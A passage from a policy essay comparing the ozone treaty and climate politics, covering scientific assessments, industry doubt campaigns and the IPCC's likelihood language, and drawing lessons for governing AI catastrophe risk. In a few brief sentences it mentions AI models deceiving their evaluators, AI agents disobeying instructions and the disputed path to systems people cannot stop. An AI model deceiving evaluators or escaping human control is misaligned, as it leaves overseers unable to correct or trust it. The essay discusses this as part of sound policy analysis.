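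The British government still opposed strict controls, and in 1985 it stopped funding the Antarctic team. The American chemical manufacturers' association paid instead. Its members hoped to avoid regulation but wanted the question settled so they could plan.

NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had started an international assessment in 1984 with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme and several other bodies. About 150 scientists spent more than a year on it and produced three volumes of nearly 1,100 pages. A small group of NASA scientists then used it to write a shorter report, *Present state of knowledge of the upper atmosphere*, which describes what scientists knew as of January 1986.

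The assessment gave rival governments a common set of data, which Benedick considered a precondition for any agreement. But the scientists still could not say how much ozone the world would lose, or what had caused the hole. Thirty years of measurements had not shown significant loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. At existing emissions, the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years. The few ground-level measurements of UV-B showed it falling.

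The scientists therefore agreed about the mechanism and the data but disagreed about the size and timing of the harm. Many AI researchers disagree about catastrophe in the same way. However, by 1986 few atmospheric scientists thought that CFCs could not deplete ozone, whereas LeCun puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at zero.

### How opponents used the uncertainty

When formal negotiations began in December 1986, the European Community was the main opponent of controls. Benedick told the senators that the Community relied on the claims of a few companies, chiefly ICI, Atochem and Hoechst, whose executives often sat on official delegations. His team found an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. In his view, some governments used uncertainty "as an excuse for delaying decisions", which is the pretext hypothesis. But Benedick was negotiating against these governments,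 and the letterhead is better evidence of who wrote the instruction than of what European ministers believed about the science.

The declassified American papers are more revealing, because officials wrote them for one another. In February 1987, Paul Gigot, a White House Fellow on leave from journalism, asked in a memo about the State Department's and the EPA's plan to reduce CFCs by 95% whether the administration had "ever decided that the science linking CFCs with ozone depletion justifies a phase-down". His doubt looks honest, since he was writing to a colleague and not to the public. But he also complained that the plan would penalise American industry and put Reagan on the same side as Germany's Green Party, and he wanted to freeze production instead. We can't tell from the memo alone whether better science would have changed his mind.

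Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, led the opposition in the cabinet. His allies included officials from the departments of Commerce and Agriculture and from the White House budget office. They questioned the science again in early 1987, after negotiations had begun, and opposed any cut beyond 20%. Some of them tried to have Benedick dismissed. According to Benedick, opponents claimed that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses, and the ridicule that followed hurt their cause.

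In May, the President's Council of Economic Advisers, which had at first been sceptical of regulation, estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, mostly from skin cancer, and that the benefits would be about 100 times the costs. The benefits would therefore still match the costs if they were only a hundredth of the estimate. The Academy's estimates of ozone loss had varied by a factor of about eight at most, so even a large scientific error was unlikely to make the policy a mistake.

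The case for cutting CFCs by another 30% was weaker, so Hodel's side had its best argument against that step. The Council estimated that it would save a further 78,700 lives, about 8% as many as the freeze and the 20% cut, and concluded only that it "also appears to be economically justified".

George Shultz, the Secretary of State, warned that reversing the American position would embarrass the country abroad. If the negotiations failed, a court would probably force the EPA to regulate CFCs anyway under the Clean Air Act, and American companies would face limits that did not apply to their foreign competitors. An official who cared mainly about American industry therefore had a reason to prefer a treaty. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry coalition of about 500 producers and users, had announced in September 1986 that it would accept international controls, and it stayed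 out of Hodel's campaign.

On 18 June 1987, after a meeting about the treaty, Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Within a week he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The National Security Archive calls what happened in between "something of a mystery". Benedick credits Shultz's private lobbying. The editors of the papers think the economists' analysis must also have mattered, and note that the Iran–Contra scandal had weakened the administration's conservatives.

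Europe dropped its opposition after West Germany backed deep cuts and members of Congress threatened to restrict imports from countries that refused controls. On 16 September, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by the end of the 1990s, and to freeze their use of three related chemicals called halons. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply.

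### The proof and the phase-out

While diplomats were finishing the treaty, scientists were flying a converted spy plane into the Antarctic ozone hole. They found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in Molina and Rowland's cycle, rose. Preliminary results came out about two weeks after the signing. The full explanation involved clouds of ice particles, which earlier models had left out. These clouds form in the cold of the polar winter and speed up the release of chlorine. Macmillan's environmental science textbook uses the Montreal Protocol as an example of precaution because the definitive studies by Susan Solomon, an American atmospheric chemist, did not appear until 1988.

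In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, published its review of all the earlier measurements and the new Antarctic ones. The panel concluded that CFCs and halons had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. It also found that between 1969 and 1986 the ozone layer had thinned slightly but measurably over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. The models behind the treaty had predicted neither the hole nor this thinning, so they were probably underestimating future losses.

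On 4 March, DuPont's chairman wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 24 March, nine days after the panel announced its findings, the company said it would stop making CFCs. This is good evidence that proof can change a company's position, although DuPont also expected to sell the substitutes.

| Date | State of the science | What governments and companies did |
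|---|---|---|
| 1974–1978 | Untested theory | Several countries restricted aerosols |
| March 1985 | No significant loss reported | Vienna Convention, with no binding cuts |
| May 1985 | Discovery of the hole, cause unknown | Britain stopped funding the team that found it |
| 1986 | International assessment; size of future losses uncertain | American industry accepted international controls |
| September 1987 | Cause of the hole still unproven | Montreal Protocol, with a 50% cut |
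| March 1988 | CFCs shown to cause the hole; losses found elsewhere | DuPont announced that it would stop production |
| 1990 | Further evidence of damage | Agreement to end CFC use |

In London in 1990, governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete ban on CFCs. earth.fm's *Back from the brink* gives the deadlines as 2000 for industrialised countries and 2010 for developing ones. Governments had therefore agreed to halve CFCs before there was proof, but made the expensive commitment to eliminate them only afterwards. The hypothesis that disagreement blocks action fits the ban much better than it fits the original treaty.

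China and India did not join the treaty in the two years after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, despite the scientific proof. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early in the talks, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." In London, the rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for substitutes, with more money available if China and India took part. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Their timing suggests that cost, not doubt about the science, had kept them out.

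### Why governments agreed

The best-known explanation of the treaty gives most of the credit to experts. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, argued that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, spread it to governments and manufacturers, and influenced how soon and how strictly governments acted. This fits the American case well, since scientists at NASA and officials at the EPA kept attention on the issue in the early 1980s, when estimates of the damage were falling.

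But Haas defined the community so broadly that its influence is hard to test. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the members according to Haas, includes Molina, Rowland and Farman, but also Benedick and John Negroponte, the Assistant Secretary of State who urged Shultz to intervene. If officials who fought for the treaty count as members, the community was bound to look influential, and a sceptic could say that one part of the American government defeated another.

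Litfin, in *Ozone Discourse*, agreed that a small group of experts without ordinary political power achieved a great deal, but emphasised how people presented the knowledge. Scientists' findings did not point to a particular policy, and both sides used them. The American officials who wanted controls talked less about the models' uncertain forecasts of ozone loss and more about how much chlorine was building up in the atmosphere, which was easier to calculate. It also strengthened the case for deep cuts, because CFCs last so long that emissions would have to fall by about 85% just to stop chlorine concentrations from rising.

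Litfin also gave the ozone hole a large role, although the negotiators had agreed not to rely on it while its cause was unknown. In this account, the hole helped the treaty's supporters by making a sudden disaster easier to imagine and precaution seem more reasonable. This is plausible but difficult to prove, since hardly anyone in the negotiations would have admitted being influenced by a finding that was officially irrelevant.

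Edward Parson's 2003 history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* put more weight on scientific assessments. Before 1986, each side could choose the national report that suited it. This became harder with the assessment led by NASA and WMO, because it had so many respected authors from so many countries. The assessment limited what a government could plausibly claim, though it left some uncertainty. Once scientists had combined their results in one authoritative assessment, Sarewitz's warning that more science tends to give each side more support for its position was less true.

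The Montreal Protocol then made assessment permanent. According to NOAA's chronology, expert panels review the atmospheric science, the effects on health and the environment, and the technology and economics before governments meet to decide whether to tighten the rules. Parson thought the technology panels were especially important. Their members included engineers from companies that used CFCs, who could tell governments which uses the companies could give up and how soon. Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN Panel gives governments comparable advice about which restrictions on AI would be practical, because neither recommends policies.

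Other scholars start with the role of business. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, accepted that regulation can force companies to innovate, but argued that this account omits the power companies have through their control of technology. Ozone depletion had a mainly technological solution, so the few firms able to produce substitutes strongly influenced how quickly governments could act. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986, the same year American industry accepted controls.

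Benedick attributes the industry's change to the growing scientific consensus, whereas Falkner's argument suggests that companies also saw a market they could lead. The dates are not enough to show which explanation is right, because the international assessment appeared in the same year as the industry's change. The treaty's targets could not be met with the best technology of 1987, and companies found most of the alternatives after signing had guaranteed that the market for CFCs would shrink. This counts against the idea that existing substitutes made the treaty easy. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington, and AT&T soon announced a citrus-based solvent for cleaning circuit boards.

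These explanations are largely compatible, but they differ on the role of scientific agreement. The assessment seems to have been necessary for the treaty, since rival governments had little else in common. It was not sufficient, because Hodel's faction and the European Community had the same assessment and still resisted. Low expected costs, the threat of American regulation and the support of American companies together defeated them. If the costs had been higher, the same scientific doubts might well have prevailed.

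### Whether ozone was a threat to humanity

Losing the ozone layer completely would endanger most life on land. Benedick said in 2001 that the probable effects had been "strikingly clear for the negotiators" and would have been "global and fatal" within decades. That is hard to reconcile with his description of the science at the time as speculative, and he may have been speaking with hindsight.

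In 1987 the people who wanted controls spoke more cautiously. Environmental groups mostly avoided apocalyptic language, and Benedick forbade his delegation to exaggerate because overstatement would have helped his opponents. The governments that signed the *Montreal Protocol* referred in its preamble to "adverse effects on human health and the environment". The Council of Economic Advisers compared deaths from cancer with costs to industry, as economists do for road safety or air pollution. A president who believed that humanity's survival was at stake would have had little need to ask whether the last 30% was worth the money.

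Ozone was treated as a security issue mostly after the treaty was signed. Hough, in *Ecological Security*, describes a 1989 proposal by Jessica Mathews, a former member of the US National Security Council, to make ozone depletion, climate change and deforestation matters of state security because they could destabilise whole regions. Even then, the aim was mainly to protect the security of states.

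Jaap de Wilde, one of the founders of securitization theory, argues in *Environmental Security Deconstructed* that activists may describe an environmental problem as a threat to survival simply to get it onto the political agenda. Once governments create ministries and treaties to deal with the problem, it becomes part of ordinary politics. The ozone problem closely followed this second step, with regular meetings, expert panels and a budget. But activists had made relatively little use of the language of survival, so Corry's concept of riskification, a lasting programme of precaution rather than an emergency response, describes the treaty better.

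Nathan Sears classified the ozone hole differently, as at least a partial success of macrosecuritization. It was one of his shorter cases. It is not among the three main case studies in the thesis abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, and Belfield does not mention it among the successes in *Nathan Sears*. The classification probably follows from how Sears defined failure, which occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to authority presents an issue as a threat to humanity and states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or remove the danger. States did respond strongly enough to CFCs.

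That definition is based on what states did about the danger, and the cabinet papers contain little evidence that leaders had accepted that ozone loss threatened human survival. If the ozone treaty still counts as a success, governments can protect humanity without first agreeing that its survival is at risk. The EPA estimates that the treaty, which relied on regulation most officials would have considered normal, will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

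### How ozone differs from AI

Instruments can measure ozone, so people who disagreed about CFCs in 1986 could name the evidence that would settle the dispute, and they had it two years later. Few such measurements exist for AI catastrophe. Researchers can test whether a model deceives its evaluators, but they disagree about how far such a result applies to more capable systems. Official definitions of loss of control also differ on whether the loss must be irreversible.

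Chemists also understood how the harm would happen. They could study each reaction in a laboratory and then look for its products in the stratosphere. For AI, experts dispute the central step, in which a system that sometimes disobeys becomes one that people cannot stop. Yet knowing the mechanism did not enable anyone to predict the ozone hole, and governments were fortunate that it appeared over an almost uninhabited continent and that the damage was reversible. Governments that wait to understand a danger may still learn about its threshold too late.

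A few companies made CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The most advanced AI systems also come from a few companies, which should make regulation easier, but for some of them AI is the whole business. Anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy it without building a factory. CFCs also had no great military value, so the United States and the Soviet Union could both give them up during the Cold War without fearing that the other would gain a decisive advantage by cheating.

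The largest difference may be what people had to give up. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, so customers lost very little once engineers had found replacements. The nearest substitute for superintelligent AI would be a system that provides most of the benefits without the dangerous abilities, such as the AI without goals of its own that Bengio's LawZero is trying to build. Nobody knows yet whether it would be good enough for companies and governments to accept instead of the systems they are racing to develop.

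## Climate change and the limits of scientific consensus

Climate scientists eventually agreed much more firmly than ozone scientists had in 1987, but governments did less in response. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988, records that agreement. Every five to eight years, hundreds of scientists review the published research for the IPCC.

The IPCC is intergovernmental because of a disagreement within the US government. In 1985 an international meeting of scientists in Villach, Austria, called for a climate treaty modelled on the Vienna Convention. According to Allan, the EPA and the State Department wanted to start the process, but the Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. The Reagan administration, which was in no hurry to cut emissions, then backed a scientific body led by government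 representatives, and so helped design the institution that would judge how serious climate change was.

### From "a decade or more" to "unequivocal"

The IPCC's wording changed most on the question of whether people are warming the planet.

| IPCC report | Human causation | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Emissions will cause warming, but "unequivocal detection" is unlikely "for a decade or more" | 1992: Framework Convention, with no binding cuts |
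| 1995 | "A discernible human influence on global climate" | 1997: Kyoto Protocol, with binding cuts for rich countries |
| 2001 | Most recent warming is "likely" due to greenhouse gases | 2001: the United States rejected Kyoto |
| 2007 | "Very likely" | 2009: talks in Copenhagen failed to produce a new binding treaty |
| 2013 | "Extremely likely" that humans are the dominant cause | 2015: Paris Agreement, with voluntary national pledges |
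| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet | 2021: agreement in Glasgow to "phase down" coal power |

In 1990 scientists were certain that greenhouse gases would warm the planet, but they could not yet distinguish the effect from natural variation. Governments adopted the Framework Convention anyway. *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018) quotes its objective of keeping greenhouse gases below the level that would cause "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". As with ozone, governments reached an agreement before scientists had proof, but this time they promised very little.

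The Kyoto Protocol required rich countries to cut their emissions to an average of 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Governments accepted those binding targets when the IPCC had reported only a "discernible" human influence on the climate. By the time of the Paris Agreement, scientists were at least 95% sure that humans were the main cause of warming since the mid-20th century, yet each country chose its own target. Paris covered nearly every country, while Kyoto's targets covered only the rich ones, so Paris was not simply weaker. But if a lack of scientific agreement had been the main thing holding governments back, their obligations should have become stricter as scientists became more certain.

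### What the IPCC's words mean

The IPCC gives its likelihood terms fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale of confidence runs from very low to very high. The scientists choose a level based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree about it. They can therefore report a probability and also warn readers that the evidence for it is thin or disputed.

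The IPCC used both its confidence and likelihood scales to describe climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2013 it had high confidence that the figure was extremely unlikely to be below 1°C, and medium confidence that it was very unlikely to be above 6°C. Its "likely" range was 1.5–4.5°C, the same range that American scientists had given in 1979. The IPCC had become almost certain that humans were causing the warming, but it had made little progress on estimating how much to expect. Grundmann points out that, depending on the true value, the problem could be anything from minimal to catastrophic.

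"Very unlikely" is also less comforting than it sounds, since on this scale it covers probabilities of up to 10%. The median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, a 5% chance of extinction, would count as "very unlikely" too, and a minister who saw only that label could easily stop worrying.

### Line-by-line approval

IPCC scientists write a long main report and a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from member governments then meet the scientists, usually for about a week, to go through the summary line by line. Every government has to accept every sentence, but the scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the main report. In Madrid in 1995, delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait fought the finding on human influence on the climate, and the word "discernible" in that finding came out of the argument.

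This procedure gives oil exporters a chance to weaken the text but also makes it hard for them to disown. In August 2021 Saudi Arabia, Russia and India approved the word "unequivocal" along with all the other members. Governments had less chance to weaken the International AI Safety Report, because its writers kept the final say, but they can disown it more easily because none of them has endorsed its findings.

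In securitization theory's terms, the audience formally accepted the scientists' factual claim about the climate, but not that it justified exceptional measures.

### Counting the papers

Because diplomats helped shape the IPCC's summaries, several researchers looked for agreement in the scientific literature itself. In the best-known early count, *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), the historian Oreskes reported on 928 abstracts of papers from 1993 to 2003 that a database had returned for "global climate change". Three quarters explicitly or implicitly accepted that people were changing the climate, and none disagreed. The rest dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position.

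Cook and colleagues (2013) had volunteers rate a much larger sample of 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. About 66% took no position on the cause of warming, 32.6% endorsed human causation, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. The famous 97% figure is the share of endorsements among abstracts that took a position.

Critics objected to excluding the two thirds of abstracts that took no position, but scientists rarely use an abstract to restate what their colleagues already accept. Cook's team also asked scientists to rate their own full papers. Only about 36% of those papers took no position, and 97% of the rest endorsed the consensus, the same share as among the abstracts.

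Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 published since 2012 and found only four that were sceptical. They put the consensus above 99%, but their headline calculation counts papers that took no position as part of the consensus, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Cook's.

All three studies measured agreement that people are warming the planet, not agreement about how bad the warming will be. In Cook's study, only 64 abstracts explicitly attributed more than half of the warming to people. Grundmann calls the claims on which scientists agree "minimalist". Campaigners sometimes blur the difference between agreement on the cause and agreement on the severity. The Center for Climate Change Communication's *America Misled* (2023) condenses the subject into ten words, among them "experts agree" and "it's bad". The three studies support only the first of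 these, although there is other evidence for the second.

Contrasting united climate scientists with divided AI researchers often means comparing answers to a modest question with answers to an extreme one. The finding that people cause warming resembles the finding that AI agents sometimes disobey instructions, which few researchers would dispute. The question of whether AI could cause extinction is more like the question of whether warming could end civilisation, and climate scientists have no 97% consensus on that either.

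### The oil industry's plan

Fossil fuel companies had a reason to make scientific agreement on climate change look weaker than it was. In 1991, American coal and electricity companies drew up a strategy to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". The fullest record of the reasoning is the *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998), a draft from April 1998, four months after the Kyoto Protocol was adopted. Walker circulated it for the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association. People from Exxon, Chevron and the electricity firm Southern Company helped write it, along with staff from several conservative policy groups.

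The team defined victory in advance as the point when "average citizens" recognised uncertainties in climate science, journalists gave "balance" to challengers, and supporters of Kyoto appeared "out of touch with reality". They proposed to recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the debate. They also wanted a data centre in Washington, costing $5 million over at least two years, to serve as "a sound scientific alternative to the IPCC". Another $600,000 would go to media work and $300,000 to outreach to politicians, schools and others.

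The plan explains why the team chose to focus on science. Opponents of Kyoto had mostly argued that it would be expensive and would put the United States at a disadvantage. The team thought these arguments were valid but politically weak, because they let others accuse the country of putting "its own lifestyle above the greater concerns of mankind". The team argued that American negotiators would be in "a stronger moral position" if the science did not support the treaty. It also cited a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", in which 58% said they were more likely to oppose Kyoto after hearing that some scientists doubted human causation. The plan gives no comparison group, so the survey is poor evidence of how much difference the message made.

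This comes close to a written statement of the pretext hypothesis. The team already opposed the treaty because of its cost and wanted a more respectable reason. They may also have believed that reason, because they wrote that "most true climate scientists" shared their view, though the IPCC had found a human influence on climate more than two years earlier. The plan was a draft that still needed funding, so it is evidence of the team's aims but not of what they achieved. It was public by 27 April, when a member of the House of Representatives attacked it in a speech (Congressional Record, 1998).

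### The Luntz memo and the Bush administration

Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, gave politicians similar advice in a memo that became public in the early 2000s. CorpWatch's *Memo Exposes Bush's New Greenwash Strategy* quotes the memo's central instruction, to keep "the lack of scientific certainty" at the front of the argument. Luntz reasoned that voters would change their minds about global warming if they thought the science was settled. He also warned that economic arguments won applause at the Chamber of Commerce but were the least effective with ordinary Americans.

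Luntz confirmed that the passage was his in a 2006 interview, Frontline's *Frank Luntz*. He said the science had been uncertain in 1997 and 1998, when he did most of the writing, and that he would no longer include the passage. But the memo mentions a decision on arsenic in drinking water that President Bush made in November 2001, so Luntz was still working on it after the IPCC's 2001 report. He also wrote in the memo that the scientific debate was "closing" against his side but was "not yet closed". Someone who was simply unsure about the science would have had little reason to describe the debate that way.

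Luntz told Frontline that he had personally opposed Kyoto because he expected countries such as China and India to ignore its rules while the United States obeyed them. His objection was about rivals and fairness, and it didn't depend on doubts about climate change.

It is harder to show whether officials followed this advice. When an interviewer told Luntz that the administration had followed his memo "like the Bible", he replied that the administration's choice of words was its own business. Bush's letter to four senators in March 2001 is better evidence. He wrote that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol because it exempted most of the world and would seriously harm the American economy. He mentioned "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge" only when explaining why he would not limit carbon dioxide from power plants, and he raised electricity prices first.

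One of the clearest cases on the public record of officials exaggerating scientific disagreement is that of Philip Cooney, who edited government climate reports at the White House in 2002 and 2003 to make the science seem less certain. In one draft he inserted "significant and fundamental" before the word "uncertainties". Cooney was a lawyer without scientific training who had been a lobbyist for the American Petroleum Institute. After the *New York Times* exposed the edits in 2005, he went to work for ExxonMobil.

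However, doubt may not have defeated Kyoto in the United States. In July 1997, before the treaty existed, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against signing any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy. Even senators who accepted the science voted for it. President Clinton later signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate. The API team was therefore attacking a treaty that already lacked the votes. Its campaign may have mattered more afterwards, by making it easier for politicians not to propose an alternative.

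### When the doubt goes and the decision stays

A later American dispute partly tests the pretext hypothesis, which predicts that officials will find another reason if they lose the first. In 2009 the EPA formally found that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare, and this "endangerment finding" became the basis for federal limits on emissions from cars. In 2025 the agency proposed to repeal the finding, relying partly on a draft report by a small group of climate sceptics. It completed the repeal in February 2026.

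States, cities and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) quotes their July 2026 motion, in which they argued that the EPA had changed its reasoning. They said the agency first used the sceptics' report to argue that regulating cars would be "futile", then said in the final rule that it was not relying on the report and reached the same conclusion from a new analysis. Menton, who supports the repeal, considers the complaint trivial and describes the sceptics as leading experts.

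The Environmental Law Institute's *Defending the Indefensible* argues that the outcome was decided in advance, because the head of the EPA had announced his aim in March 2025 and the administration did not consult a broad panel of experts. These accounts come from the repeal's opponents, and an agency may drop a weak argument because it expects to lose. Even so, the decision stayed the same after the report was introduced and after it was dropped, as the pretext hypothesis predicts.

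### Agreement without enough action

Doubt of this kind was strongest in the United States and a few other countries. Most governments elsewhere accepted the IPCC's findings, so the world's emissions are a fairer measure of what consensus achieved. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) estimates that people will emit 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2026. In 1990, when the IPCC first reported, they emitted about 23 billion.

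The 2026 figure is 0.4% lower than the year before. The researchers attribute the fall partly to the war in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies, and do not expect the fall to last. Including deforestation and other changes in land use, they project a total of 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion. Katz-Rosene (2026) points out in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* that this would be the most in any year.

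Countries with the same science also acted differently. The European Union has cut its emissions by more than a third since 1990, while China's have more than quadrupled. Chinese delegates approved the same IPCC summaries as European ones, but China was getting rich by burning coal, which explains the difference better than any disagreement about physics. Cost has also favoured cleaner energy. Solar panels, wind turbines and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in energy demand, according to the Global Carbon Project, largely because they have become cheap. Subsidies from governments worried about the climate helped make them cheap, so the consensus probably deserves some of the credit.

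The consensus also did not persuade every great power to treat climate change as a security matter. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a Security Council resolution that would have made climate-related risks part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. Twelve of the fifteen members voted for it, China abstained, India voted against, and Russia vetoed it. Russia's ambassador argued that the draft would politicise a scientific and economic question and distract the Council from the real causes of conflicts. India's ambassador wanted to keep the subject in the UN climate talks, where all countries have a voice, and complained that rich countries had not kept their promises there.

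Four months earlier both governments had approved the word "unequivocal", and neither cited doubt about human causation as its reason for opposing the draft. But the draft was about whether warming contributes to wars, which is more disputed than whether humans cause warming. Grundmann includes violent conflict in a list of "sometimes far-fetched or implausible" things that people have linked to climate change. The draft also would have required little, and it was mainly meant to protect unstable countries from conflict, not humanity from extinction. The veto is therefore good evidence that scientific agreement doesn't settle who should have authority over a problem, but only modest evidence about macrosecuritization.

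### What the language of catastrophe achieved

Scientists had tried something closer to macrosecuritization in 1988, when the Toronto conference compared the consequences of altering the atmosphere to nuclear war. Allan notes that the conference presented humanity as a whole, not the state, as under threat. It also recommended cutting emissions by 20% by 2005.

The language did have effects, most clearly in Europe. In 1986 the German Physical Society warned of a "climate catastrophe". The next year the West German parliament set up a commission, which recommended a 30% cut in emissions. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, spoke in 1988 of a climatic instability that nature could not cope with. By 1990 the European Commission had committed itself to keeping emissions at that year's level until 2000, without a precise estimate of the costs or benefits.

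By 1992 governments were describing climate change as a milder threat. That year's Framework Convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gases within a time frame that lets ecosystems adapt, food production continue and economies grow. In Allan's reading, this keeps the Toronto scientists' fear that the climate would change too fast for people to adjust. But it drops their urgency, because a government can believe for decades that it is managing the speed of climate change without treating any particular year as an emergency.

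Allan is pessimistic about repeating the strategy. Most of the harm from climate change lies in the future, so warnings of catastrophe can lose credibility when the catastrophe does not happen when predicted. Researchers who warn about AI run the same risk if they attach early dates to their predictions. Allan also doubts that more scientific facts would remove the political obstacles, and suggests that scientists might do better to describe a future that people would want.

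### Why ozone was easier

Grundmann rejects the usual lesson from the Montreal Protocol, that scientists should speak with one voice, and thinks the IPCC's founders built their institution on it. His argument goes back to *Ozone and climate* (2006), which contrasts the ambitious rules governments agreed on ozone, when the science was uncertain, with the modest ones they agreed on climate, despite a broad scientific consensus. The article attributes success to public expectations of action and pressure from leading countries, based on an analysis of media coverage.

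By 2018 Grundmann put more weight on the nature of the problems themselves. A "tame" problem, such as ozone depletion, has a definite and recognizable solution. Governments could ban the chemicals and wait for chlorine in the atmosphere to fall. Climate change is a "wicked" problem, with no agreed test of success. Governments might aim at a temperature, a concentration of carbon dioxide or a total quantity of emissions, and scientists disagree about how these relate. Grundmann lists twelve proposed responses, from nuclear power and carbon taxes to vegetarian diets and the abolition of capitalism. Many of them conflict, and accepting the IPCC's summary in full does not settle which to choose.

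The distinction is useful, but it relies partly on hindsight. Companies found most of the substitutes for CFCs only after the treaty, so regulation helped make the ozone problem tame. Grundmann himself suggests dividing climate change into smaller problems, such as steel or electricity, each with its own measure of success.

Like CFCs, AI has few producers. But as with climate change, nobody has agreed on what would count as success. For AI, this is because researchers have no accepted test of whether a very capable system is safe.

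The ozone and climate cases suggest that complete scientific consensus is neither necessary nor sufficient for governments to act. Governments acted on ozone without it, though the negotiators did agree about how CFCs might do harm, and AI researchers have less in common than that. On climate change, consensus seems to have been much better at producing negotiations than at getting governments to accept high costs. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, who are critical of the IPCC, credit its first report with helping to start the negotiations for the 1992 convention and its second with contributing to Kyoto. If AI researchers all came to agree with Hinton, the climate precedent suggests that a convention would follow fairly soon and binding limits much later, if at all.

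### What a search for agreement can leave out

A body that seeks consensus may also understate risks. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that once governments had accepted the basic science, they needed a full account of the uncertainty more than further agreement. In their view, the IPCC's focus on expected outcomes had fixed certain numbers in policymakers' minds and obscured the extreme possibilities.

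Their main example was sea level. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18–59 cm by 2100. That range covered the expansion of warming water, the melting of glaciers and the slow response of the ice sheets. It left out the possibility of ice in Greenland and West Antarctica sliding into the sea much faster, because the models could not represent that process. Yet scientists had seen something like it in early 2002, when a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up in a few weeks and the glaciers behind it sped up.

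West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. The IPCC's 2001 summary included an estimate of what it might contribute after 2100, but the 2007 summary left this out. The 2007 range for sea-level rise this century was also narrower, with a lower maximum, which made the projections look more certain even though understanding of the ice sheets had become less secure. Extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* compare this with ozone research before the discovery of the ozone hole, when assessments played down the reactions on ice particles that turned out to cause it because most researchers had discounted them.

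James Hansen, the NASA climate modeller, blamed a wider habit of caution among scientists. "We may rue reticence, if it serves to lock in future disasters," he wrote (Hansen, 2007).

*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter replying to Oppenheimer and colleagues, called several of their statements misleading and denied that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The 2007 summary did warn that larger rises were possible and that nobody knew enough to give an upper bound. But a range in centimetres is much easier to remember and to put in a planning document than a warning about what the range omits.

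Another possible explanation for the missing estimate is that scientists no longer had a consensus to report. *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012) reprints the abstract of a study by Jessica O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, who interviewed people involved in the IPCC's work. They found that scientists had agreed about West Antarctica in 2001, but that the agreement broke down before 2007, partly because of new observations and partly because of how the IPCC organised its writing groups.

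In 2021 the IPCC found a way to include extreme sea-level rise. It gave a likely range for each emissions scenario and added that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high, a possibility it labelled "low confidence". A scientific body can therefore describe a disputed catastrophe without endorsing the prediction, if its members agree that the dispute is real.

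An AI panel would find this harder because AI researchers disagree about whether the catastrophic process exists, while the ice-sheet experts disagreed about the extreme end of a process they all accepted. If every member had to approve every sentence, the easiest compromise would be to write only about today's systems and leave out extinction and loss of control. Pressure to agree can also silence doubters, and *Scientific consensus-seeking* cites philosophers who accuse consensus-driven assessments of masking legitimate disagreement. The UN Panel's July summary did this when it warned of catastrophe without mentioning the experts who doubt it.

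Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed shorter reports on particular dangers, written quickly by small groups and "perhaps even by competing teams". For AI, a team of worried researchers and a team of sceptics could each set out its best case and say what evidence would change its mind. But officials could quote whichever team suited them, and the most expensive item in the oil industry's plan was, after all, an alternative to the IPCC. Competing reports would be more useful if one body commissioned both, published who had paid for them and made each team answer the other.

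## Nuclear winter, a disputed threat during the Cold War

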